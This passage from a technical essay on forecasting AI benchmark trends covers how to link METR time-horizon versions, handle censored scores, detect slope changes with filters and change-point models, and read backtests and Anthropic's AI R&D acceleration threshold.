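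As with the ECI, the data don't fix the zero or the unit of ability. If we multiply every ability and difficulty by $A$, add $B$ to each, and divide every discrimination by $A$, all the predictions stay the same. Two versions fitted separately therefore give abilities related by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = A\,\theta_{\text{old}} + B$$

with $A$ and $B$ unknown. An anchor item is a task that both versions contain unchanged, so its two difficulty estimates contain information about $A$ and $B$. Suppose two anchor items have difficulties of 0 and 2 on the old scale and −1 and 2 on the new one. Then $A$ is 1.5 and $B$ is −1, and a model with an old ability of 3 has a new ability of 3.5. In practice a forecaster would use many anchor items, since each difficulty estimate is noisy.

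An anchor item only works if it stays equally hard. If its solution leaks into training data, newer models solve it more often, and the fit overestimates their ability.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0. It removed 15 of the 170 original tasks, updated 53 and added 73. The 102 unchanged tasks could serve as anchor items. METR also changed its testing software, but this explains only a small part of the changes in the scores.

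The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals around the estimates for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This 21% change is more than twice as large as any ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two trends also use somewhat different sets of models.

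Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, linked the two versions through seven models that METR had scored on both, using a regression on the log scale:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

The estimated slope $\beta$ was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If $\beta$ were 1, the new version would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. At 1.206, each doubling on the old scale becomes 1.206 doublings on the new one. Taken at face value, that shortens a doubling time of seven months to $7/1.206$, or 5.8 months, even if the AI systems are the same. The 95% interval gives a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months.

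A forecaster who starts from today's much longer horizons shouldn't apply Costa's slope mechanically. The seven models fall into two clusters, with two versions of GPT-4 below ten minutes and five later models between about one and five hours. METR's January table gives a slope of about 1.26 for all seven but only 1.03 for the five later ones, so nearly all of the stretch comes from GPT-4's lower scores. Above an hour, the new version looks more like a uniform increase of about 23%, although five models are too few to rule out a slope of 1.2.

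Costa calculates that seven models are enough to reliably detect a stretch only if it is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models, assuming the same noise and a similar spread of scores. He recommends choosing models from across the old range. This is hard to do after the benchmark has changed, because developers withdraw old models. That was one reason METR rescored fewer than half of its models, and it rescored none from before 2023. Its estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the trend behind that estimate combines the new scores with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

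### How an unlinked change becomes an acceleration

Suppose the two versions agree at a horizon of one hour and the true slope is 1.206. The first assumption was nearly true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 and 60 minutes). A model with a horizon of five hours on the old tasks would then have a horizon of about seven hours on the new ones. The difference is 0.48 doublings, or more than three months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

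If a forecaster gives a filter scores from the old tasks through December and from the new tasks starting in January, the filter treats the difference between the two sets of scores as forecast error and raises its estimates of both the level and the slope. Later scores rise 21% faster than they would have on the old tasks, so they appear to confirm the steeper slope.

A frozen line has a different problem, because its forecasts are still on the old scale and look too low against the new scores. An unlinked change of version can therefore make updating seem better than fitting once when nothing about AI has changed. To avoid this, the forecaster can include the link in the measurement equation:

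$$y_i = \begin{cases} \ell_i + \varepsilon_i & \text{old version} \\ \alpha + \beta\,\ell_i + \varepsilon_i & \text{new version} \end{cases}$$

The ordinary Kalman filter still works for any fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But seven models leave both constants uncertain, so the forecaster should run the filter for many plausible pairs and average the forecasts, giving more weight to pairs that fit the common models better.

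*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that put growth at about tenfold a year, took METR's January update as confirmation that progress had become much faster since 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 110 days. The old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so the results for newer models were enough to support the tenfold figure. The further drop to 89 days came with the change of benchmark version and is weaker evidence of an acceleration.

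How much a new version stretches the scores also depends on the units. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. For six models that took both, Costa found that the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentage. An analyst using log-odds could conclude that the new test merely shifts the scores, while one using logarithms could conclude that it nearly doubles every gain.

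Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement. If so, whether capability is accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale. This objection is serious for claims about capability in general, but less serious for a forecast of METR's next score on a named version of its benchmark, because that forecast can be right or wrong regardless of how much improvement a doubling represents.

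### How little the public records overlap

Linking two measures requires systems that have been measured on both, and there are few of these. Costa collected public measurements of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon in Costa's data. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A curve from compute to time horizon could therefore be fitted only to the seven systems with both measurements, all of them closed models released before 2026.

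Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR, so most of this evidence changes at once when METR changes its tasks. By Costa's measure of concentration, the sample is roughly equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. Costa selected these results partly to relate compute to capability, so the 73% doesn't describe all evidence about AI. The ECI, for instance, draws on dozens of benchmarks, but forecasters can't use it to measure directly how far METR's new tasks have stretched the horizon scale.

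### Results that only give a lower limit

METR's newer tasks soon became too easy as well. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, which explains METR's warning about measurements above that length.

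Statisticians call a result censored when all they know is that it lies beyond some limit. An exact score enters the likelihood as a probability density at that score. A censored one enters as the probability of a measurement at or above the limit $c$:

$$P(y \ge c \mid \ell) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell - c}{\sqrt{R}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If we measure horizons in doublings above one hour, 16 hours corresponds to $c = 4$. METR's interval corresponds to measurement noise of about 0.69 doublings. With that noise, the probability of measuring 16 hours or more is 27% if the true horizon is 12 hours, 50% if it is 16 hours and 99.8% if it is 64 hours. Such a result is evidence against low horizons, but it barely distinguishes between high ones.

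The table shows how three forecasts should change if each has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings before the result arrives.

| Forecast before the result | Entered as "at least 16 h" | Entered as exactly 16 h | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 15.1 h | 13.3 h | 12 h |
| 32 h | 33.5 h | 25.2 h | 32 h |
| 64 h | 64.3 h | 39.6 h | 64 h |

Suppose a forecaster predicts 64 hours, but the benchmark can only show that the model reached "at least 16 hours". That result is consistent with the forecast, but entering it as exactly 16 hours lowers the forecast to 40. If later models also exceed the limit and the forecaster records each of them as 16, the series goes flat and the estimated slope falls towards zero.

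Dropping the result seems to do little harm in the table, at least for the higher forecasts, but the error would grow as more results were dropped. The forecaster would be removing results because they were high, so among the models released later, only the weaker ones would remain, and the trend through them would be too low.

A censored result leaves a lopsided distribution, so the Kalman formulas are no longer exact. The forecaster can approximate this distribution with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, or calculate the probabilities on a fine grid of levels and slopes. Either method takes little computing for a few dozen results.

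METR considers its measurement of Mythos reliable only up to 16 hours, and the tail probability ignores the upper end of METR's interval. A forecaster who trusted the whole interval could use it as an ordinary noisy measurement centred near 22 hours, but METR's warning about reliability is a reason to prefer the tail probability.

Results on individual tasks make this choice unnecessary. If a model solves every task, the likelihood of its results under the item-response model is the product of the success probabilities $P_{ij}$, which levels off at 1 as ability grows. A perfect score therefore sets a soft lower limit on the model's ability without any special rule.

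Censoring also makes forecasts harder to score. If we know only that the outcome is at least 16 hours, the log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability for that range. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours, gave that range a probability of about 76%. A forecast with the same spread and a median of 100 hours would have given it 99.9%. The log scores are 0.28 and 0.001, a small difference for two forecasts whose medians are two doublings apart.

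### METR's longer tasks

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to longer tasks and used a new estimation method, MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, Astra's time horizon is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below the 100 hours she guessed in March. But she made both forecasts before METR changed the tasks and the method.

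The new doubling time of 3.6 months calls for the same caution. METR's previous tasks gave 4.3 months for models since 2023, so the new estimate implies growth about 19% faster. A stretch as large as the one Costa found between the two earlier versions would produce this increase by itself. Some of the increase may be real acceleration, but finding out how much requires scoring models on both suites, including some with long horizons.

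There is also less human data for the longer tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks in January, and Faisal reports that the times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Even with perfect times, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty for AI should keep rising with human time at the rate seen so far. The benchmark would show another false burst of progress if difficulty levelled off beyond 30 hours, or a false slowdown if it rose more steeply. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, because checks on a straight-line model won't detect such a bend.

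Some of the new tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to support a trend.

Linking METR's benchmark versions to each other also doesn't show how their results relate to ordinary work. According to Faisal, the investor Ramez Naam used company data to estimate 80% horizons on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

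### Scores as published at the time

A backtest should give each method only the scores that forecasters had on the starting date, which economists call the data's vintage for that date. Someone forecasting in September 2025 would have seen a horizon of about 138 minutes for GPT-5. In January 2026 METR revised it to 214 minutes, which is 0.63 doublings higher, or more than four months of progress at one doubling every seven months. A backtest that starts in September 2025 should therefore use the original score, because nobody knew the revised one at the time.

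Published scores can change even when the tasks don't. On 3 March 2026 METR revised scores after correcting a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. This may be why Costa's slope, from data frozen in August, is 1.206 while the slope in the January table is 1.26. Backtests also have to account for publication delays. METR tested Mythos Preview in March but published the result on 8 May, so a backtest that starts in April has to leave it out.

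The problem is harder to notice with the ECI, because each new benchmark can shift the scores of old models. The current score of a 2024 model therefore contains information from 2026. Revised scores probably help a moving-slope filter most, because it relies heavily on the newest models, which usually have the fewest benchmark results when they first enter the index.

A fair comparison also requires choosing in advance which published score will count as the outcome. The simplest choice is the first score published for a model, provided the benchmark version hasn't changed since the forecast. Costa asks forecasters to publish a frozen backtest protocol along with the benchmark version and the linking function. Forecasters can reconstruct many of METR's vintages from its public data, code and dated change log. But METR's Time Horizon 1.0 series ends in November 2025, so a forecast made on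 that version for late 2026 can be scored only by linking that version to a newer one.

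## How do the two methods respond when training practice changes?

When developers change how they train models, the trend in scores can change even if the benchmark stays the same. A forecast updated with each result can reflect this change, but only after enough results have arrived to distinguish the change from noise.

### What changed in 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It trained them with much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, a method that works best on problems whose answers a program can check. The models also use much more computation for each answer. Epoch AI points out that these changes came over a few months, so "reasoning model" is a loose label.

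DeepSeek's models show how much the new training could add. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as V3 and released it 25 days later. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took about 18% more compute. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. At the pace of earlier models, that gain would have taken about 13 months.

Epoch AI fits two separate lines to the ECI frontier, with slopes of 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it. Its earlier analysis, on data up to December 2025, fitted one line that could bend once. The slope of that line rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 in April 2024, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same kind of analysis on METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

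The estimated date of the bend, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model was released, and even the 90% interval ends in August. When OpenAI released that model, o1-preview, Epoch's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models, so the frontier jumped as well as getting steeper. The fitted curve can bend but not jump, so it probably bent early to make up the difference. Epoch's two separate lines cross in February 2024.

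### How long a change takes to show

Suppose a benchmark index rises by 6 points a year and then starts rising by 14. With one result per quarter, the next three results will on average be 2, 4 and 6 points above the old line. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these gaps are 1.3, 2.7 and 4 standard deviations. More generally, if the slope changes by $\Delta b$ points a year and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap reaches $z$ standard deviations after

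$$k = \frac{4z\sigma}{\Delta b}$$

quarters. A forecaster who wants faster detection has to accept more false alarms. If the alarm goes off whenever a result is two standard deviations above the line, there is an 81% chance of catching this change by the second quarter, but a false alarm about once every 11 years. At three standard deviations, false alarms come less than once a century, but the chance of catching the change by the second quarter is only 40%. By the third quarter it is 90%.

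These figures assume that the forecaster knows the old line exactly. But GPT-4 and o1-preview were only 18 months apart, long enough for six quarterly results. A line fitted to six results has an uncertain slope, so its forecasts become less certain the further it is extended. Including this uncertainty shrinks the first three gaps to 1.0, 1.7 and 2.4 standard deviations, and the gap after a year is only 2.8.

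The real break was easier to notice at first because of the jump. o1-mini was 4 points above the line for non-reasoning models, still inside the 90% band that Epoch AI draws around it. o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, was 8 points above the line and well outside the band. (Epoch fitted that line with later data, so a forecaster at the time would have had a less certain one.)

The jump was visible within three months, but the steeper slope took about a year longer to confirm. In December 2024, a sceptic could have said that reasoning gave a one-off gain and that progress would continue from o1 at 6 points a year. Later models beat that forecast by 2 points in June 2025 (o3-pro), 3.5 in August (GPT-5) and 6.5 in December (GPT-5.2 Pro). If each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1, so these gaps are 0.9, 1.7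 and 3.1 standard deviations. A fit to all the records in between would have shown the steeper slope somewhat sooner.

Even in hindsight, the evidence for a bend was moderate. Epoch AI compared a bent line with a straight one on 17 frontier scores and got a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the bend. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then have given the bend a probability of 85%. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve in that analysis.

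### Assigning a probability to every break date

A change-point model considers every possible break date at once. The standard algorithm is the one that Adams and MacKay set out in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). It tracks the run length $r$, the number of results since the last break, and keeps a probability for each possible value. When a result arrives, the forecaster does the following:

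1. For each run length, forecast the result using only the data since the supposed break. Let $\pi_r$ be the probability density which that forecast gave to the actual score.
2. Let each run continue, which multiplies its probability by $\pi_r(1-H)$ and raises its length by one.
3. Set aside some probability for a new regime that starts with the next result. This is the sum over all runs of their probability times $\pi_r H$.
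4. Divide everything by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Forecast the next result by averaging the forecasts for all run lengths:

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t}) = \sum_r p(y_{t+1}\mid r, y_{1:t})\;P(r\mid y_{1:t})$$

The hazard rate $H$ is the probability that a regime ends at this step, given that it has lasted until now. If breaks are equally likely at any time and the average regime lasts $\lambda$ steps, then $H = 1/\lambda$. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains that a smaller $\lambda$ makes the method more sensitive. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) warns that badly chosen settings make the forecasts worse.

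Adams and MacKay also assume that the new regime's parameters are independent of the old ones. For AI benchmarks, this would discard the current level of capability at every break, so it makes more sense to keep the level and let only the slope change.

In the quarterly example, suppose breaks come once every five years on average ($H = 0.05$) and change the slope by an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 points a year. After a result 2 points above the old line, the probability of a break is still 5%. It rises to 56% after a second result, 4 points above the line, and to more than 99.9% after a third, 6 points above.

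The assumed hazard rate matters most in the middle of this sequence. After two results, the probability is 19% if we assume one break every 25 years and 87% if we assume one every 15 months. After three results, it is above 99% either way. Adams and MacKay had far more data, including 4,050 measurements from drilling a well and more than a century of coal-mine explosions. Epoch's line for reasoning models is based on only 13 records, so the assumed hazard rate matters much more of the time in AI forecasting.

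A switching model is closely related to a changepoint model, but it has a fixed set of regimes, such as "slow" and "fast", and can return to one it has left. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that the run-length calculation is essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, the usual form of switching model. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a switch of this kind, with horizons returning to doubling every seven months. Even a temporary fast regime has a lasting effect on the level. By the post's figures, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months.

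### Comparing four responses

The table compares four methods on the quarterly example. The middle columns show how much too low each method's one-year-ahead forecast is when made two and four quarters after the slope rises. The last column covers a case where the trend hasn't changed but the newest score is 4 points too high by luck.

| Method | Too low after two quarters | Too low after four quarters | Too high after one lucky score |
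|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen line | 12.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Line refitted on the last two years | 7.9 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Filter with a drifting slope | 4.9 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Change-point model | 5.7 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

For simplicity, all other scores fall exactly on the trend, and every method starts with the correct old line. The filter's slope variance grows by 0.3 (points per quarter)² each quarter, which corresponds to one change of this size about every three years. This drift is slower than in the earlier ECI example.

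The filter adapts fastest at first, but it also overreacts most to a lucky score. Even after the next result returns to the old trend, the filter's year-ahead forecast is still 2.1 points too high, compared with 0.1 for the change-point model. The two-year window adapts slowly because it gives full weight to results from before the break until they drop out. Its slope takes seven quarters to reach 14.

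The change-point model has an advantage here because the example contains the kind of break it assumes. If the slope drifted gradually, the Kalman filter would probably do better. The two methods also represent uncertainty differently. After two quarters, the change-point forecast has one cluster of outcomes near the old line, with a probability of 44%, and another 11 to 13 points higher. Its average is 6.3 points above the old line, which falls between the clusters and is a fairly unlikely outcome. A Kalman filter's forecast is always a single bell curve, so it can't show two separate clusters.

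### Outliers and early breaks

The first result after a break and a lucky score on the old trend can look identical. Suppose 5% of results have errors four times as large as usual, perhaps because of contaminated tasks or a testing mistake. A single result 4 points above trend then has a 59% probability of being ordinary noise, a 22% probability of being an outlier and a 19% probability of marking a break. No algorithm can distinguish these cases without another result or outside information.

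Rejecting outliers delays the response to a break, while accepting every result leads to false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to widen the interval immediately and wait for the next result before moving the central forecast very far. The change-point algorithm tends to widen the interval by itself. In the drilling data, Adams and MacKay's forecasts became more uncertain immediately after each detected break, because the new regime had so few results.

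Outside information can make the delay much shorter. o1-mini scored 4 points above the old line, which gives a 24% probability of a break if the hazard rate is 5% per quarter (without the allowance for outliers). A forecaster who knew that OpenAI had changed its training method might have raised the hazard rate for that quarter to 50%, and the same score would have given an 85% probability. Epoch does something similar in its current analysis by sorting models by how they work instead of searching the scores for the date of a break.

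### Could the 2024 acceleration be an artefact?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both show progress accelerating in 2024, but both might have given increasing weight to the skills models were improving at fastest. New benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at around the same time as reasoning models. An index whose weights shift in this way can accelerate even when every underlying ability improves at a steady pace.

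Suppose reasoning ability always rises by 14 points a year and everything else by 4. An index that weights reasoning at 20% rises by 6 points a year, and one that weights it at 100% rises by 14. The shift in weights has to be extreme to explain the whole acceleration, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

METR's task suite has a similar weakness because it combines very short tasks with longer ones that have many steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% adds 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but raises success on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. Progress can therefore seem to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

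One known distortion in METR's scale, however, makes the acceleration in time horizons look smaller. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that makes progress there look too fast. The best models were in that range from early 2023 until October 2024, when the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes. This is also when Epoch AI dates the acceleration. Correcting for the distortion would lower the estimated growth rate before the acceleration, and so increase the change in rate.

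In Epoch AI's April report, an index built from individual maths questions also accelerated, and so did the ECI when Epoch adjusted for more frequent releases. But an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to write machine-learning code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, though it also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The evidence fits a real acceleration in those subjects, with less elsewhere, better than it fits a pure artefact.

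Revenue can't share a benchmark's faults, but its recent growth is weak evidence of an acceleration at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and provides little information about capabilities in 2024. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the revenue and keeps growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 6.6-fold in the third.

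The dispute matters less for someone forecasting the ECI itself. Even if the choice of benchmarks caused the steeper trend, the index will keep following it for as long as Epoch adds benchmarks of the same kind.

### A second acceleration at one company?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this would be a further acceleration beyond the one in 2024.

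The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

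Epoch's public scores provide a rough check on METR's figure. Anthropic's best model scored 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus), 146.9 in September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2). The score rose by 12.9 points a year in the first period and 24.4 in the second, a ratio of 1.9. An error of 1.5 points in the middle score alone would change the ratio to 1.7 or 2.1. Epoch also revised its method before the last score, so the close match with METR's figure is partly luck.

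The public scores suggest a third explanation for the lower figure across all developers, which is that Anthropic fell behind and then caught up. Claude 3 Opus set a record, but by September 2025 Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5. If we use GPT-5's score of 150 as the middle point, the ratio falls to just under 1.5, so this could explain much of the difference between Anthropic and the industry.

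Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

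Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) concludes that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end, though AI was automating some parts of it, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A modest speed-up could easily go unnoticed in an index that looks steady. If the slope rose by a factor of 1.3 from 14 points a year, the expected gap would, by the formula above, take more than a year to reach three standard deviations.

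Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI systems that help to improve themselves were a major factor in the company's recent gains (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). AI could contribute a good deal to each new model without making the index rise faster, for instance if the remaining progress was getting harder. An acceleration may also have begun too recently to show in October.

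### Safety policies that depend on a change in slope

This statistical problem has practical consequences for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research.

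METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2. Its 95% interval implies a roughly 40% probability that the true ratio is above 2, so whether the condition is met depends on the standard of proof. A policy would not take effect if it required the central estimate or the whole interval to exceed 2, but it would if it required only a substantial chance that the ratio does. The choice of baseline and benchmarks matters just as much, since METR's alternative analyses give ratios both above and below 2.

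A single threshold also makes small differences in wording important. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

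If the old pace was 14 points a year, a doubling and a 1.7-fold speed-up differ by 4.2 points a year. Even a forecaster who knew the old pace exactly would need about nine months of quarterly results to separate them by two standard deviations. If the pace had doubled, a forecaster who waited for that certainty would see scores rise as much in those nine months as they used to in 18.

Asking staff how much AI helps them would be quicker, but METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's earlier survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. The word "expect" in the policy is a better way to avoid the delay, because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it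 had observed from current models.

### Forecasting a break before it happens

All the updating methods detect a break only after it has begun. On the day before OpenAI released o1-preview, the filter, the two-year window and the frozen line would all have projected roughly the old slope. The change-point model would have too, but it would also have given some probability to a break, based entirely on its prior.

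If a trend has a 5% chance of breaking each quarter, the chance of at least one break is 19% over one year and 46% over three. A slope change of 8 points a year halfway through a three-year forecast moves the end point by 12 points. A forecast that ignores possible breaks can have a well-calibrated interval for the next quarter but a much too narrow one for the third year. Epoch AI's published 90% band around its trend allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for another break.

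The frequency of breaks is hard to estimate from the record. There has been one in the three and a half years since GPT-4, which is compatible, at the 90% level, with anything from one every 68 years to one every nine months. A forecaster could count other changes, such as the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026, but would then have to decide which ones affect the frontier enough to matter.

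A constant hazard rate also gives no information about when a break will come. As *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) explains, the hazard function determines the expected length of each regime, and a constant rate means that a break is no more likely after five years than after one. A forecaster with a causal theory can do better. In a change-point model, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts would mean a hazard rate that rises with reinforcement learning's share of compute spending, and a new slope probably lower than the present one. If AI is speeding up its own development, the hazard rate should rise too, but the new slope is more likely to be steeper.

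## Which methods have forecast AI benchmarks better in backtests?

Most of the comparisons so far used invented trends or illustrative noise settings, so they show how each method behaves but not how well it would have forecast real scores. The published backtests support two fairly modest conclusions: recent results predict better than old ones, and a single straight line has been the wrong shape for most of the capability measures tested. No published study appears to have compared a recursive filter with both a frozen fit and a refit on AI benchmarks and checked how often each method's intervals contained the outcome.

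### How a backtest divides the past

The simplest backtest fits a curve to the data up to one past date and compares it with what came later. Ho and colleagues tested their straight line this way as of September 2024, which they chose as a hard case. This is a real test of a trend fitted once, but it uses only one starting date.

An expanding-window test uses many. The forecaster fits the curve to an initial stretch of data, forecasts the later results, records the errors, adds one observation to the data and starts again. If $\hat y_{i\mid c}$ is the forecast of result $i$ from data up to a cutoff date $c$, the error over the next $h$ months is

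$$\text{RMSE}_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{c\,<\,t_i\,\le\, c+h}\big(y_i-\hat y_{i\mid c}\big)^2}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of results in those months. The average over all cutoffs is the method's score. The forecaster estimates the curve afresh at every cutoff, so an expanding-window test measures refits. To include a frozen fit, the forecaster has to keep the curve from the first cutoff and score it on the same later results.

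The held-out data also need to come later than the data used for fitting. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's task results into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, without using release dates. That is a sound way to choose a success curve, but it doesn't test a forecast. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* didn't test a forecast either, because it compared its four trend shapes by how well they would predict single results left out of the fit. Any smooth curve can predict a missing result in the middle of the record from the results around it.

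### Eight curves and four measures

The most relevant backtest for frontier forecasting is in Epoch AI's April 2026 report. It covers the ECI (first cutoff June 2024), the logarithm of METR's time horizon (January 2024), an index of maths questions (September 2024) and an index based on WeirdML (January 2025), the machine-learning test without outside tools.

Epoch compared a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves that accelerate. The gentlest of these five bends upwards only slightly, while the steepest, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch measured errors for the next result and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose six months as its main horizon in advance. Choosing in advance matters because an analyst who picks from five horizons afterwards can often find one that favours a preferred curve.

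The pair of lines did best on the ECI, time horizons and maths, while the single straight line did best on WeirdML. Several accelerating curves also did well on each of the first three measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch tested the rankings by removing one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in a daily series, and ranking the curves again. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch calls this method approximate. The main conclusions also held in four versions of the data: records only, the main numbered releases of three large developers, and two daily series. One of the daily series draws a straight line from each record to the next. If Epoch drew those lines before splitting the data, a training window that ended between two records would contain information about the next one. The other three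 versions don't have this problem.

The six-month horizon includes every result in the six months after the cutoff, so if results arrive evenly, the average forecast is for only three months ahead. The test also scores only point errors, so two curves with the same central forecasts would get the same score even if one had well-calibrated intervals and the other had intervals that were far too narrow.

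All eight methods were refits, so the report compares trend shapes and doesn't test a filter or a frozen fit. It does show that refitting can't make up for a badly shaped trend. The single straight line was refit with every new result and still lost on three of the four measures. The method that won on those three let the slope change. Allowing for a changing slope is also the reason to use a moving-slope filter, but a filter has to detect the change from the scores alone.

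Winning on three measures is weaker evidence than three independent wins would be, because the same companies' models appear in all three, the ECI and the maths index both use FrontierMath, and all three series contain the same break. There is also little independent data over time, since only three full six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping. If two methods are equally good and the periods are independent, one or the other will win all three a quarter of the time.

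### Hindsight in the winning curve

Forecasters could not have used Epoch's winning curve at the start of the test, because its second line is fitted to reasoning models and companies had released none by June 2024, the first cutoff for the ECI. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day that September, but two scores from one day don't determine a slope. Forecasters could first fit a separate line in December, when OpenAI released o1, and could first check a six-month forecast from it in June 2025, a year after the test began. Until then, a forecaster who chose curves by their track record would have had little reason to prefer the pair of lines.

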